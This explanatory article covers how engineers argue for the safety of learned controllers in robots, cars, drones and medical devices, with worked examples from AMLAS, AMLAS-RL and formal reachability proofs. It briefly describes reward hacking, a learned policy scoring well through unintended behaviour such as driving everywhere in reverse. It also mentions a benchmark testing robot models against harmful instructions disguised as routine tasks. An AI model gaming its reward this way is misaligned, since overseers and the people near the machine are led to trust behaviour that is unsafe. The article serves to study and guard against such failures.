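# Safety assurance of learned controllers in robots and other cyber-physical systems

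## What is a learned controller, and why is its safety hard to show?

A learned controller is a trained model, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into commands for a machine such as a car, a drone, a factory robot or an insulin pump. These machines are cyber-physical systems, which use software to sense and act on physical processes. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence that an outsider can check, that such a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use. For conventional control software, much of that evidence comes from the code. A learned controller has very little code, and its behaviour depends on numbers produced by training, from a few thousand to several billion.

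### The closed loop

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses automatic emergency braking as its running example. Sensors such as a camera and a radar measure the road ahead. Software estimates how far away the nearest obstacle is and how fast the gap is closing, then decides whether to brake. Braking slows the car, which changes the gap, and the sensors measure the new gap. Control engineers call the car the plant, meaning the physical thing under control, and describe it with equations of motion. The controller and the plant form a closed loop, in which each affects the other many times a second.

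For a stationary obstacle the equations are short. With gap *d*, speed *v*, braking deceleration *a* and a small time step Δt:

d_next = d − v·Δt
v_next = v − a·Δt

The controller chooses the deceleration *a*, which together with the speed *v* determines the braking distance, v²/(2a). A car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) that brakes at 7.5 m/s² needs 15 metres to stop. If half a second passes before the brakes take effect, the car travels another 7.5 metres first. A car can therefore be unsafe even if its network recognises every pedestrian correctly, because the network may do so too late.

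Rueß and Burton write the safety requirement for the whole loop as EB(S) ⊆ S, where S is the safety envelope, a set of states that the designers know to be safe. Emergency braking (EB) that starts anywhere in S must keep the car in S. A needless emergency stop can also cause severe harm.

### Three kinds of learned controller

The simplest kind of learned controller is a small feedforward network. It takes a few numbers, such as gap and speed, and passes them through a few layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs *x* by a table of weights *W*, adds constants *b*, and replaces negative results with zero, which is written max(0, Wx + b). Nothing carries over from one time step to the next. Engineers often train such a network to imitate an existing controller that is too slow or too bulky to run on board.

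Reinforcement learning is a way of training, so a reinforcement-learning policy may have exactly the same few layers inside and differ in where its weights come from. The learner tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward *rₜ* at each step *t*. Training adjusts the weights to raise the expected total, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This creates a safety problem because rare accidents barely change the expected total. If a crash loses 1,000 points and happens once in a million runs, it lowers the expected total by 0.001 points, which is far too little to steer training away from it.

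Vision-language-action models are much larger. They build on models already trained on images and text, and they turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. One open model, OpenVLA, has about seven billion parameters. Many produce movements in batches because each pass through the network is slow relative to the arm's motion. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), reports that a model called π0 predicts 50 movements at once. At 50 movements per second, the robot carries out 25 of them before the model plans again. In that half second, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 75 centimetres. Local feedback and safety monitoring may continue during this time, but new camera images do not change the planned movements unless something interrupts them.

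### A humanoid on a Mercedes-Benz line

Models of this third kind have been tried in working factories. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model that Parada (2026) presented as the company's most capable. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes an accompanying proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots sorted loose metal brackets into designated containers with a 96% success rate. One model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

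*谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said a few weeks of further training had improved performance markedly, and that little of it was lost in the move to the real line. This is encouraging because skills often transfer badly, but it is not evidence of performance on other tasks, since a success rate applies only to the task tested and the conditions of the trial. For the previous model, humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists company figures for the Apollo robot of 92% for unscrewing a light bulb, 36% for screwing one in and 32% for a task with a dustpan.

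Neither Gasgoo nor EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) breaks down the other 4%. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) adds that Google DeepMind disclosed no trial count, task duration or line cycle time, so the 96% could be 24 successes in 25 attempts or 9,600 in 10,000.

It is easy to think of failures that would differ enormously in their consequences:

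- A bracket slips to the floor, and someone loses a few seconds picking it up.
- A bracket lands in the wrong container and ends up in the wrong car.
- The hand closes on a worker's fingers.

Each of these lowers the success rate by the same amount. Harm can also occur in the 96% of attempts that succeed. A robot could swing its elbow through the place where a worker's head was a second earlier, then deliver the bracket correctly, and the attempt would still count as a success.

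Even a full list of failures would not show what caused them. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot told to fetch and wash a cup. Its gripper closes but does not secure the cup. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grip may not have suited the cup, or the movement may have come too late. The label "missed grasp" fits all three causes, but each needs a different fix.

Alongside the model, Google DeepMind released a safety test that checks whether robot models resist harmful instructions disguised as routine tasks. According to EconoTimes, the company described the test as narrower than a broad measure of robot safety. A robot could score perfectly on it and still injure someone by dropping a heavy part.

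### Hazards, risks and failures per hour

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving arm or a heavy part held at head height. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The operating domain is the stated set of conditions under which someone claims the system is safe, including the place, speed, light, people and tasks. For a bracket-sorting robot, it might specify the bin, the types of bracket, the lighting, a maximum arm speed, and that nobody is within a metre and a half. The safety claim does not apply outside those conditions, even if the robot performs well there.

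A safety function is one whose failure would immediately raise the risk of harm. The standard example is a protective stop, in which a scanner detects a person and a circuit halts the robot. Engineers usually build it from simple, dedicated parts, separate from whatever controls the task. Google DeepMind also distinguishes learned behavior from safety functions. It designed its models before version 2.5 to stop when they detected people entering the work area, but its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Such learned behavior is useful, but a factory cannot count it as its protective stop. When it announced Gemini Robotics 2 in July, Google DeepMind (2026) described a layered approach that combines traditional physical safety measures with safety frameworks for AI.

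A stop can be "safety-rated" under the machinery standard ISO 13849-1, which assigns safety functions performance levels from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range of expected dangerous failures per hour of operation. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act when someone needs it, so a scanner that halts the robot for no reason does not count.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures, running day and night |
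|---|---|---|
| a | at least 10⁻⁵, under 10⁻⁴ | about 1 to 11 years |
| b | at least 3 × 10⁻⁶, under 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 38 years |
| c | at least 10⁻⁶, under 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 38 to 114 years |
| d | at least 10⁻⁷, under 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | under 10⁻⁷ | more than about 1,140 years |

The safety functions of industrial robots are commonly required to meet level d, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Suppose the Mercedes-Benz robot handles one bracket a minute. A 4% failure rate then means 2.4 failed attempts an hour, or 2.4 million in a million hours. If the sorting itself had to meet level d, fewer than one of those 2.4 million failures could be dangerous. The comparison is loose, because a performance level applies to a safety function and not to the task, but it gives an idea of how far apart the two scales are. The 96% success rate can't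 show that the robot meets such a limit, because it doesn't measure how many failures are dangerous.

Engineers work out a dangerous failure rate largely from how often relays, sensors and processors break, how much redundancy the circuit has, and what share of faults its self-tests catch. This method rests on the assumption that danger comes from something breaking, but trained weights do not wear out, and no table lists their failure rate. Rueß and Burton point out that a system with learned parts can cause harm while every component works as built, as when lens flare distorts an image or a manhole cover returns a false radar echo and the software misinterprets the data.

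### Why checking the code no longer works

A conventional protective stop might be required to cut motor power within 100 milliseconds if the scanner detects a person within 1.5 metres. A programmer writes a few lines of code to do that. A reviewer traces the requirement to those lines, testers run them with a person at 1.4 and at 1.6 metres, and a coverage tool lists any lines that the tests never ran. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions behind this process as explicit specifications, predictable interfaces, traceable execution and correctness that someone can check independently. The paper is about machines that use large pretrained models, but much of the difficulty of assuring them also arises with far smaller networks.

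The first difficulty is specifying what the network must do. The formula EB(S) ⊆ S is a good requirement for the braking system as a whole, but the network's share of it is something like "report a pedestrian whenever the image contains one", and nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. Developers use a collection of labelled examples instead of a definition. Rueß and Burton observe, however, that current certification regimes call for correct and complete specifications before operation begins.

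Part of this difficulty comes from the driving task, not from the network. Hand-written braking software meets the same manhole covers, and nobody has a complete specification of traffic for it either. Rueß and Burton distinguish difficulties caused by the task from those caused by the technique. But a programmer who writes a rule for radar echoes makes an explicit assumption that a reviewer can dispute, while training produces only weights, which contain no such explicit assumption.

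This is also why tracing fails. A trained network has no line of code for "stop for people", so an engineer cannot correct that behaviour by editing one place.

Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. The program that runs a network consists mostly of multiplications and additions in a loop, so a single input can execute every line. Coverage then reaches 100% after one test, which doesn't show how the network will behave on any other input. Researchers have proposed alternative measures that count how many of a network's neurons a set of tests activates. Zheng and colleagues conclude that testing based mainly on neural coverage, model accuracy or the diversity of inputs provides limited evidence about the system's safety.

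Then there is the loop itself. Each action changes the next input, so small errors can build on one another. Take a car that steers itself along a lane. At every step its controller adds a steering error worth 1 centimetre of drift, and the loop multiplies whatever drift already exists by a factor *k*:

drift_next = k · drift + 1 cm

With k = 0.9 the loop corrects itself, and the drift settles at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 centimetres. With k = 1.1 it reaches 11.6 metres after 50 steps. The controller's error per step is the same in both cases, and a test on recorded images would measure only that error. In practice the drift is usually worse than this equation predicts, because a drifting car's camera captures views that were rare in the controller's training data, which increases the error per step.

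Gao and colleagues report an experiment in which checks on individual actions did not detect this kind of build-up. To save computing time, researchers let a robot model reuse old values for nine tenths of a set of visual features. Its success rate on a standard set of tasks fell from 100% to 68%, and to 31% when the model dropped the features altogether. Periodically processing the image in full brought the success rate back to 98%.

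The survey also reports a possible effect of timing. OpenVLA's developers stored the model's weights less precisely to save memory. The robot succeeded in 71.3% of attempts with the original weights, 71.9% with 4 bits per weight, and only 58.1% with 8 bits, even though 8 bits is more precise than 4. They attribute the drop to the 8-bit version running more slowly, which changed how the loop behaved. With only 80 attempts per version, chance alone could produce a gap that large a little less than one time in ten, so the figures are only suggestive. Still, the mechanism is the same as in the braking example, and inspecting the weights would not reveal it.

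Zheng and colleagues propose a different design, in which large models help build an explicit description of the scene but do not control the machine directly. Conventional software can then reason about that description, and engineers can check it. In the Mercedes-Benz robot, by contrast, a vision-language-action model moves the arms and hands. It is an open question whether the more inspectable design can match that dexterity. Meanwhile, someone has to judge the robots that companies are building now.

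Three kinds of evidence can replace reading the code, and engineers combine them in a structured argument called an assurance case. A mathematical proof shows that the closed loop cannot reach an unsafe state, given stated starting conditions and a stated model of the plant. From the number of failures in trials, engineers can calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure, at a chosen level of confidence and for conditions like those of the trials. Operating records show how often harm occurred in real use, over far more hours or miles than a test programme could fund.

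## How is a safety argument for a learned controller built?

An assurance case, or safety case, begins with a claim about safety and works down to checkable evidence. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines it as an argument, supported by evidence, that a system will work as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". This definition applies to railway signals as well as neural networks, but for a network the hard part is deciding which claims to make and what would count as evidence for them.

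### Drawing the argument

Engineers usually draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The examples below use the braking car from the previous section, which needs a total of 22.5 metres to stop from 54 km/h.

| Element | Shape | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | States a claim | The car stops before it reaches a stationary obstacle |
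| Context | Rounded box | Sets the conditions for the claim | Dry, level road; speed up to 54 km/h |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Explains how smaller claims add up to a larger one | Argue separately about detecting and about stopping |
| Solution | Circle | Points to an item of evidence | Brake test report |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Records something the author leaves unproved | The brakes take effect within half a second |
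| Justification | Oval marked J | Gives the reason for a choice | Detection and braking use separate hardware |

The two smaller claims below the strategy would be that the sensors report any obstacle while it is still at least 30 metres ahead, and that the car then stops within 22.5 metres. Detection tests would support the first claim, and the brake test report would support the second. Arrows join each claim to whatever supports it. The notation forbids loops, so a claim can't end up supporting itself. A hollow diamond marks a claim that still lacks support.

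Drawing an argument this way doesn't make it true, as the working group points out, but it lets a reader who doubts the half-second delay point to one oval. This is useful because real cases are long. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that an air traffic control case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Some engineers prefer a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, which *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses for general AI systems. The choice of notation has little effect on what a team has to show.

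### The six stages of AMLAS

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, also from York, for deciding what to claim about a trained network, which a notation alone does not provide. The method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), has six stages. At each stage, the team gathers evidence and fills in a template for part of the safety argument. The worked example is a neural network that finds stop signs in a driverless car's camera images.

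In stage 1, the team sets the scope by working out what the car needs from the network. They start with how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, which they might judge by comparison with a careful human driver. Paterson and colleagues conclude that the network must detect stop signs in 95% of frames when a sign is within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

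These numbers can only be judged together with the rest of the car. At 30 frames a second, a false-report rate just under 1% still allows about 18 false reports a minute, so the car's decision software cannot brake based on a single frame. The 95% requirement also needs to be defined more precisely, because if it applies to all frames pooled together, a network could miss one sign in twenty in every frame and still pass.

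In stage 2 the team restates the requirements as something developers can measure on images. In the example, the network must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed, false and misplaced detections. The network must reach 0.90 in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when a sign is damaged or partly hidden. The team also has to show that a score of 0.90 guarantees the three original requirements, because a combined score can be high even when the network does poorly on one of them.

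Stage 3 deals with data, which take the place of a written specification. Paterson and colleagues ask for four properties:

- Relevance: the images resemble what the car's own camera will see. In the example the pictures come from Germany, so someone has to remove signs that do not exist on British roads.
- Accuracy: the labels are right, including the boxes around half-hidden signs.
- Balance: each kind of sign appears often enough.
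- Completeness: the images cover the conditions from stage 2. The example lists four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare and three each of daylight, obstruction and damage, which makes up to 1,728 combinations. Heavy rain turns out to be scarce, and the team fills the gap with synthetic images.

The team then divides the data into a training set, a set for the developers' own tests, and a verification set that the developers do not see.

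Stage 4 is training. Developers log their choices, such as which existing network they started from and why, and select the best of several candidates. In stage 5, verification, people other than the developers test that candidate on deliberately difficult images, such as foggy scenes in low light. They may also use formal methods, which can prove limited properties of a network.

Stage 6 covers deployment. A car's computer may need a compressed version of the network with less precise weights, and the team must repeat the tests on that hardware. The OpenVLA experiment in the previous section suggests why, since the 8-bit version did worse than the 4-bit one. The team then monitors the system in use and may return to stage 1 as a result. Paterson and colleagues report that deploying a prostate cancer tool revealed a hazard its designers had not listed, in which the tool classified a sample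 correctly but marked too little of the tissue.

This process produces a lot of documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), an independent application of AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency brake, reports 34 pieces of evidence in total. Other teams have applied the method to a wildfire alert system and to software that recommends doses for sepsis patients. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that AMLAS mainly suits networks that learn from labelled examples, and that nobody has settled how to choose the safety metrics or how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds.

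### What changes for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset to inspect, because the learner produces its own data by acting, and the situations it meets change as its behaviour changes. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) introduces AMLAS-RL, an adaptation of AMLAS for reinforcement learning.

The largest change comes in stage 3, where three plans replace the three datasets. A training plan specifies the simulator, how each practice run starts and ends, and what the team will record. An internal test plan describes how the developers will evaluate the result. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers until they have finished. The four data properties now apply mostly to the simulator, which must reproduce the real dynamics (accuracy), cover the operating domain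 (completeness) and generate the sensor readings the real machine would receive (relevance). The training plan must also bring the learner back to important states often enough (balance).

Stage 2 also changes, because a single step of a policy often has no correct answer, whereas a stop-sign network is right or wrong about each image. For example, a turn towards a danger zone may be the start of a sensible detour. The requirements therefore describe whole missions, and for a controller with full command of a vehicle, they are nearly the same as the requirements for the vehicle.

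Developers write the reward function in stage 4, and Imrie and colleagues warn against treating a high reward as evidence of safety. A policy can score well through unintended behaviour, which researchers call reward hacking. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. Verification has to include direct checks for such behaviour, and after deployment the error log must store sequences of actions, since one action seldom explains a failure.

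### The delivery vehicle

Imrie and colleagues try the method on a simulated vehicle that carries goods to a destination. Three sets of 16 range sensors, pointing in all directions, detect the goal, unsafe zones and obstacles respectively. The network takes these 48 inputs and steers the vehicle by setting the speeds of its left and right wheels. There are eight unsafe zones and one obstacle, and everything starts in a random place. The vehicle has 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep whatever it does, so a mission lasts at most 250 timesteps.

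A hazard study found that about 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, added up over a mission, could put the goods at substantial risk, and that retrieving a damaged vehicle endangers the staff who do it. Three requirements follow:

- SR1: the vehicle reaches the goal with energy left, with a probability of at least 0.6.
- SR2: it spends no more than 20 timesteps in an unsafe zone.
- SR3: it "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1".

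SR3 is ambiguous. It could mean that each mission may carry at most a 10% risk of collision, or that the risk of ever colliding, over all missions, must stay below 10%. In one set of tests, the vehicle collided in 5.4% of missions. That rate meets the per-mission limit, but it gives a 10.5% risk of at least one collision over two missions (1 − 0.946²), which exceeds the limit for all missions. Imrie and colleagues' formal version sets a limit of 0.1 for a single mission, so they probably meant the per-mission limit.

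The developers initially planned 500 training runs. Each ended at the goal, at a collision or after 500 timesteps, which is twice what the energy budget allows, to give the learner time to explore. They used two networks, one to choose the wheel speeds and the other to estimate how much reward would follow. The vehicle earned reward for getting closer to the goal and was meant to lose 0.1 points for each timestep in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision, so 100 timesteps in unsafe zones would lose it as many points as one collision. The reward didn't include the limit of 20, so nothing in training pushed the vehicle to stay within it.

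The developers then ran 1,000 random trials. The verification team ran 500 random trials and 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also recorded 5,000 more trials to build a Markov chain, a simplified model that lists the vehicle's possible situations and the probability of moving from one to another. The program PRISM calculated the results from that model.

| | Requirement | Developers' tests | Verification, random starts | Verification, starts near the obstacle | Markov chain |
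|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Reached the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | no more than 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collided | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The method showed that the vehicle violated SR1 and SR2 when it started near the obstacle, a problem the developers' own tests had missed. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle fails verification and advise going back to stage 3 to revise the plans.

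However, the vehicle's results on SR1 were close enough to the threshold that chance could explain all three. It passed by two missions in the developers' 1,000 trials and by four in the verification team's 500, and it failed by six in the 250 difficult trials. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59% would succeed in at least 602 of 1,000 trials nearly a quarter of the time. In about a third of the random trials, the vehicle neither arrived nor collided, which means it ran out of energy.

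The team checked SR2 against the averages in the table, but the requirement limits every mission. If half the missions spent no time in unsafe zones and half spent 32 timesteps there, the average would be 16 and half the missions would break the limit.

The Markov chain adds less than a reader might infer from its column. Its probabilities come from counting outcomes in 5,000 trials, so the arrival probability it produces should match the share of those trials in which the vehicle arrived. The larger sample helps, but it is not a proof about the network.

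Two of the published formulas also contain errors. The paper numbers collision as state 2 and arrival as state 3, but then requires state 2 in at least 60% of missions and state 3 in at most 10%, so the requirement as written is for frequent collisions and few arrivals. The reward formula subtracts a penalty that is already negative, which would add 10 points for each collision. The software was presumably correct, since the vehicle rarely collided, but a reviewer who had only the paper could not confirm that. Errors of this kind are easy to make in a requirement that no one tests directly.

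Set out as an argument, with the evidence against each claim included, the vehicle's case looks like this:

- Claim: the learned controller meets its safety requirements on delivery missions.
  - Context: one obstacle, eight unsafe zones, random positions, 250 units of energy.
  - Assumptions: the hazard study found every important hazard, and the simulator behaves like the real vehicle.
  - Strategy: argue over each requirement, then over deployment.
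    - Claim: it reaches the goal in at least 60% of missions.
      - Evidence: 602 of 1,000 and 304 of 500 random trials.
      - Against: 144 of 250 trials that started near the obstacle.
    - Claim: it never spends more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones.
      - Evidence: averages of 15.5 to 17.5 timesteps, which cannot establish a limit on every mission.
      - Against: an average of 23.5 when it started near the obstacle.
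    - Claim: it collides in at most 10% of missions.
      - Evidence: 27 collisions in 500 random trials and 19 in 250 difficult ones.
    - Claim: all of this remains true on a physical vehicle.
      - No evidence yet.

### An artificial pancreas and small drones

*Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2023) divides the argument differently, building on a pattern by Kaur and colleagues that separates the network from the rest of the machine. One branch assumes that the network's output is correct and argues that the rest of the system is then safe. The other argues that the output is correct. Different specialists can work on the two branches, but the safety of the whole system depends on the assumption that the network's output is correct.

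Bagheri and colleagues apply this to an artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and delivers insulin. A small network predicts glucose for the next 30 minutes from the past hour of glucose, insulin and meals. On simulated patients its typical error was 3.03 mg/dL, far below the limit of 12 the researchers had set. They then used formal verification to check whether its predictions were consistent with basic physiology, for example that glucose cannot jump by more than a set amount in five minutes. At first the network violated every property they checked. Some held after they narrowed the ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error, and a larger network satisfied a different set of properties.

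The data help explain how a network can have a small average error and still fail in these ways. Glucose was in the normal range in 99.75% of the samples and dangerously low in 0.11%, or roughly 250 of 230,000 readings. A network could predict those 250 badly with hardly any effect on its average error, yet a wrong dose of insulin does the most harm when glucose is low. An AMLAS-style argument reveals this gap because it includes a separate claim about the balance of the data, whereas reporting only the average error would not reveal it.

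*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) proposes SAFE-RL, a framework for small drones that adds questions between the claims and the evidence in a safety argument. One question is whether the system can detect situations unlike those in its training. Three engineers tried the framework on their own projects. One answered this question by describing a statistical distance measure with alarm thresholds. Another admitted to having no complete answer and assumed that the drone would already have some kind of anomaly detection. This gap might have gone unnoticed if the engineers had been asked only for supporting evidence. However, all three had helped to shape the framework, and the trial did not measure whether the questions uncovered more faults than an ordinary assurance case would.

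### The Nimrod crash

Dearstyne and colleagues chose questions because they worry that ordinary assurance cases reinforce bias. A team that must argue its machine is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias first among the objections of safety researcher Nancy Leveson, whom it describes as probably the method's best-known critic. She has made the criticism in several papers on how regulators use such cases.

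The standard example is the RAF Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, later wrote in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013) that fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before the fire. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

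Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, judged the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the main dangers. The people who wrote it had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway, and the work became a box-ticking exercise. But Haddon-Cave also concludes, in a passage reprinted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the crash, so he doesn't condemn safety cases as such. Leveson's criticism is more fundamental because it concerns how the task of making a safety case affects even competent people.

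Developers of learned controllers can train many candidates and keep the best, which creates an opportunity for bias that the Nimrod team did not have. Suppose ten versions of the delivery vehicle each have a true success rate of 58%, which is too low, and each gets 1,000 trials. The chance that at least one scores 60% or more is about two in three, and the developers could then present that version in good faith. In a fresh set of 1,000 trials, it would score below 60% about nine times in ten, which is a strong practical reason for the separate verification team in AMLAS.

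Sources disagree about how common confirmation bias is. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case without it. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2014), in the thread *NYTimes*, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs are not badly affected if the problem is so serious. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message on the same list, adds that some companies submit the same material for the same equipment under both systems, and reports no apparent systematic bias among the assessors. Both messages give the impressions of experienced people, and nobody in the exchange offers measurements.

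### Recording doubts

Supporters of assurance cases have answered the objection mainly by formally including doubts, which engineers call defeaters, in the argument. The current version of GSN lets a reviewer attach a defeater to any claim, piece of evidence or connecting arrow. In the working group's terms, a defeater can rebut a claim with a counter-argument or undercut it with contrary facts. If the challenge succeeds, the reviewer crosses out the target and checks which claims above it still have enough support.

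For the delivery vehicle, the average of 23.5 timesteps in unsafe zones defeats the claim about the limit of 20. The developers might reply that no real mission starts that close to an obstacle. If records from the delivery site confirm this, the reply defeats the challenge, but the context must then exclude such starts, and the vehicle must not operate where they could occur. If the developers have no such records, the claim remains in doubt.

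A team can misuse the practice of listing doubts about its safety argument by choosing weak ones that it knows it can answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore proposes a standard record for each doubt, which includes the reason for raising it, the assumptions behind it, how serious it would be and, if the team dismissed it, why. A reviewer can then examine the dismissals, where a biased team would do the most damage.

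Independent review is the other main safeguard, but it can fail. The company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, and *The Nimrod Review* holds it partly responsible for the failure. Reviewers also tend to know much less about a system than its developers do. According to Yu and colleagues, reviewers may have to extract the argument from hundreds of pages, and may check the presentation more than the reasoning. In GSN's own review process, reviewers first make sure they understand the argument, then check the notation, then look for missing parts, and only then challenge the reasoning. Yu and colleagues also tested four language models as reviewers, of which DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 did best. The models found some real problems but sometimes invented others or gave generic advice. Much stronger models now exist, so these results are a poor guide to what AI reviewers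 can do today.

In GSN, a small black square on an arrow or a piece of evidence points to a separate argument for trusting that arrow or evidence. In the working group's example, an insulin pump's safety argument relies on a design document. The separate argument addresses whether the word processor could have corrupted the document and whether the team used the right version. For the delivery vehicle, a square would be most valuable on the assumption about the simulator, because almost every number in the case depends on that assumption.

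Some researchers calculate a numerical confidence for the whole argument, but the results deserve little trust so far. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate the numbers to create an illusion of rigour. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed technique would give practitioners trustworthy results. The techniques' inventors usually present one example with a plausible answer, and seldom test the technique in a controlled experiment or against historical cases.

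### Do assurance cases make machines safer?

There is little evidence that safety cases work. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) notes that many international standards recommend them, including those for road vehicles and railway electronics, but that little was known about how safety experts saw their benefits. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, two of whom helped to develop AMLAS, reject some objections to safety cases, such as the belief that teams write them only at the end of a project, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They observe that the question of whether safety cases work and are worth their cost remains unanswered, as it does for most safety activities.

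Haddon-Cave's belief that a good safety case would have saved the Nimrod is an expert judgement about one aircraft. The published applications of AMLAS show that engineers can follow the method and that it sometimes turns up problems, as it did with the delivery vehicle. Neither kind of evidence establishes whether machines with an assurance case injure fewer people than similar machines without one. That would require accident records from both groups, and the groups are hard to compare because regulators tend to demand assurance cases for the most dangerous machines.

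## What can be proved about a neural network in a control loop?

Each trial of the simulated delivery vehicle in the previous section began from one position, so the evidence about all other positions was statistical. A mathematical proof covers every starting state in a stated range. Software can now find such proofs in seconds for small networks that control a machine with known equations of motion. But most of these proofs cover only a few seconds of motion, and all of them depend on assumptions about the machine that need separate evidence.

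### Following a set of states

Most of these proofs use reachability analysis. A reachable set contains every state that a system can get into from given starting states within a given time. Calculating it exactly is rarely possible, so the software calculates a larger set that is certain to contain it:

1. Choose a box of starting states, such as every gap from 79 to 100 metres combined with every speed from 30 to 30.2 metres per second.
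2. Find upper and lower limits on the network's output over the whole box.
3. Put the box and those limits through the plant's equations. The result is a new set that contains every state the machine could be in one control step later.
4. Check whether the new set touches an unsafe state.
5. Repeat from step 2, starting from the new set, until the time limit.

If no set touches an unsafe state, the machine is safe from every starting state in the box until the time limit. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the set is an overestimate and the machine may be unable to reach the unsafe states in it. To show that a controller is unsafe, the software looks for a single simulated run that breaks the requirement.

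### Bounds for a network with two neurons

Step 2 is called bound propagation, and a very small network is enough to show how it works. Suppose a car is *x* metres from the centre of its lane, and a network with two neurons steers it:

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, −x)
u = h₂ − h₁

The output *u* is a sideways speed in metres per second, which the car holds for half a second, so x_next = x + 0.5·u. The car starts anywhere within 1 metre of the centre, and the edge of the lane is 1.2 metres from the centre. Could the car be over the edge after one step?

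The simplest method replaces every number with an interval. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, each neuron lies between 0 and 1, and *u* lies between −1 and 1. Then x_next lies between −1.5 and 1.5, which goes past the edge, so the check fails. But the car is safe, because the two neurons together always give u = −x, so each step halves the drift.

The calculation failed because it combined *x* = 1 with *u* = 1, although the network outputs −1 when *x* is 1. Interval arithmetic treats each quantity as if it could take any value in its range, regardless of the others' values. *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* (Evans and Armellin, 2026) calls this the dependency problem and illustrates it by subtracting an interval from itself. For the interval from −1 to 1, the result should be 0, but interval arithmetic gives −2 to 2.

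One remedy is to split the box at *x* = 0. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, the second neuron is always 0, so *u* lies between −1 and 0 and x_next between −0.5 and 1. By symmetry, the other half gives x_next between −1 and 0.5. Together the two ranges cover −1 to 1, which is inside the lane.

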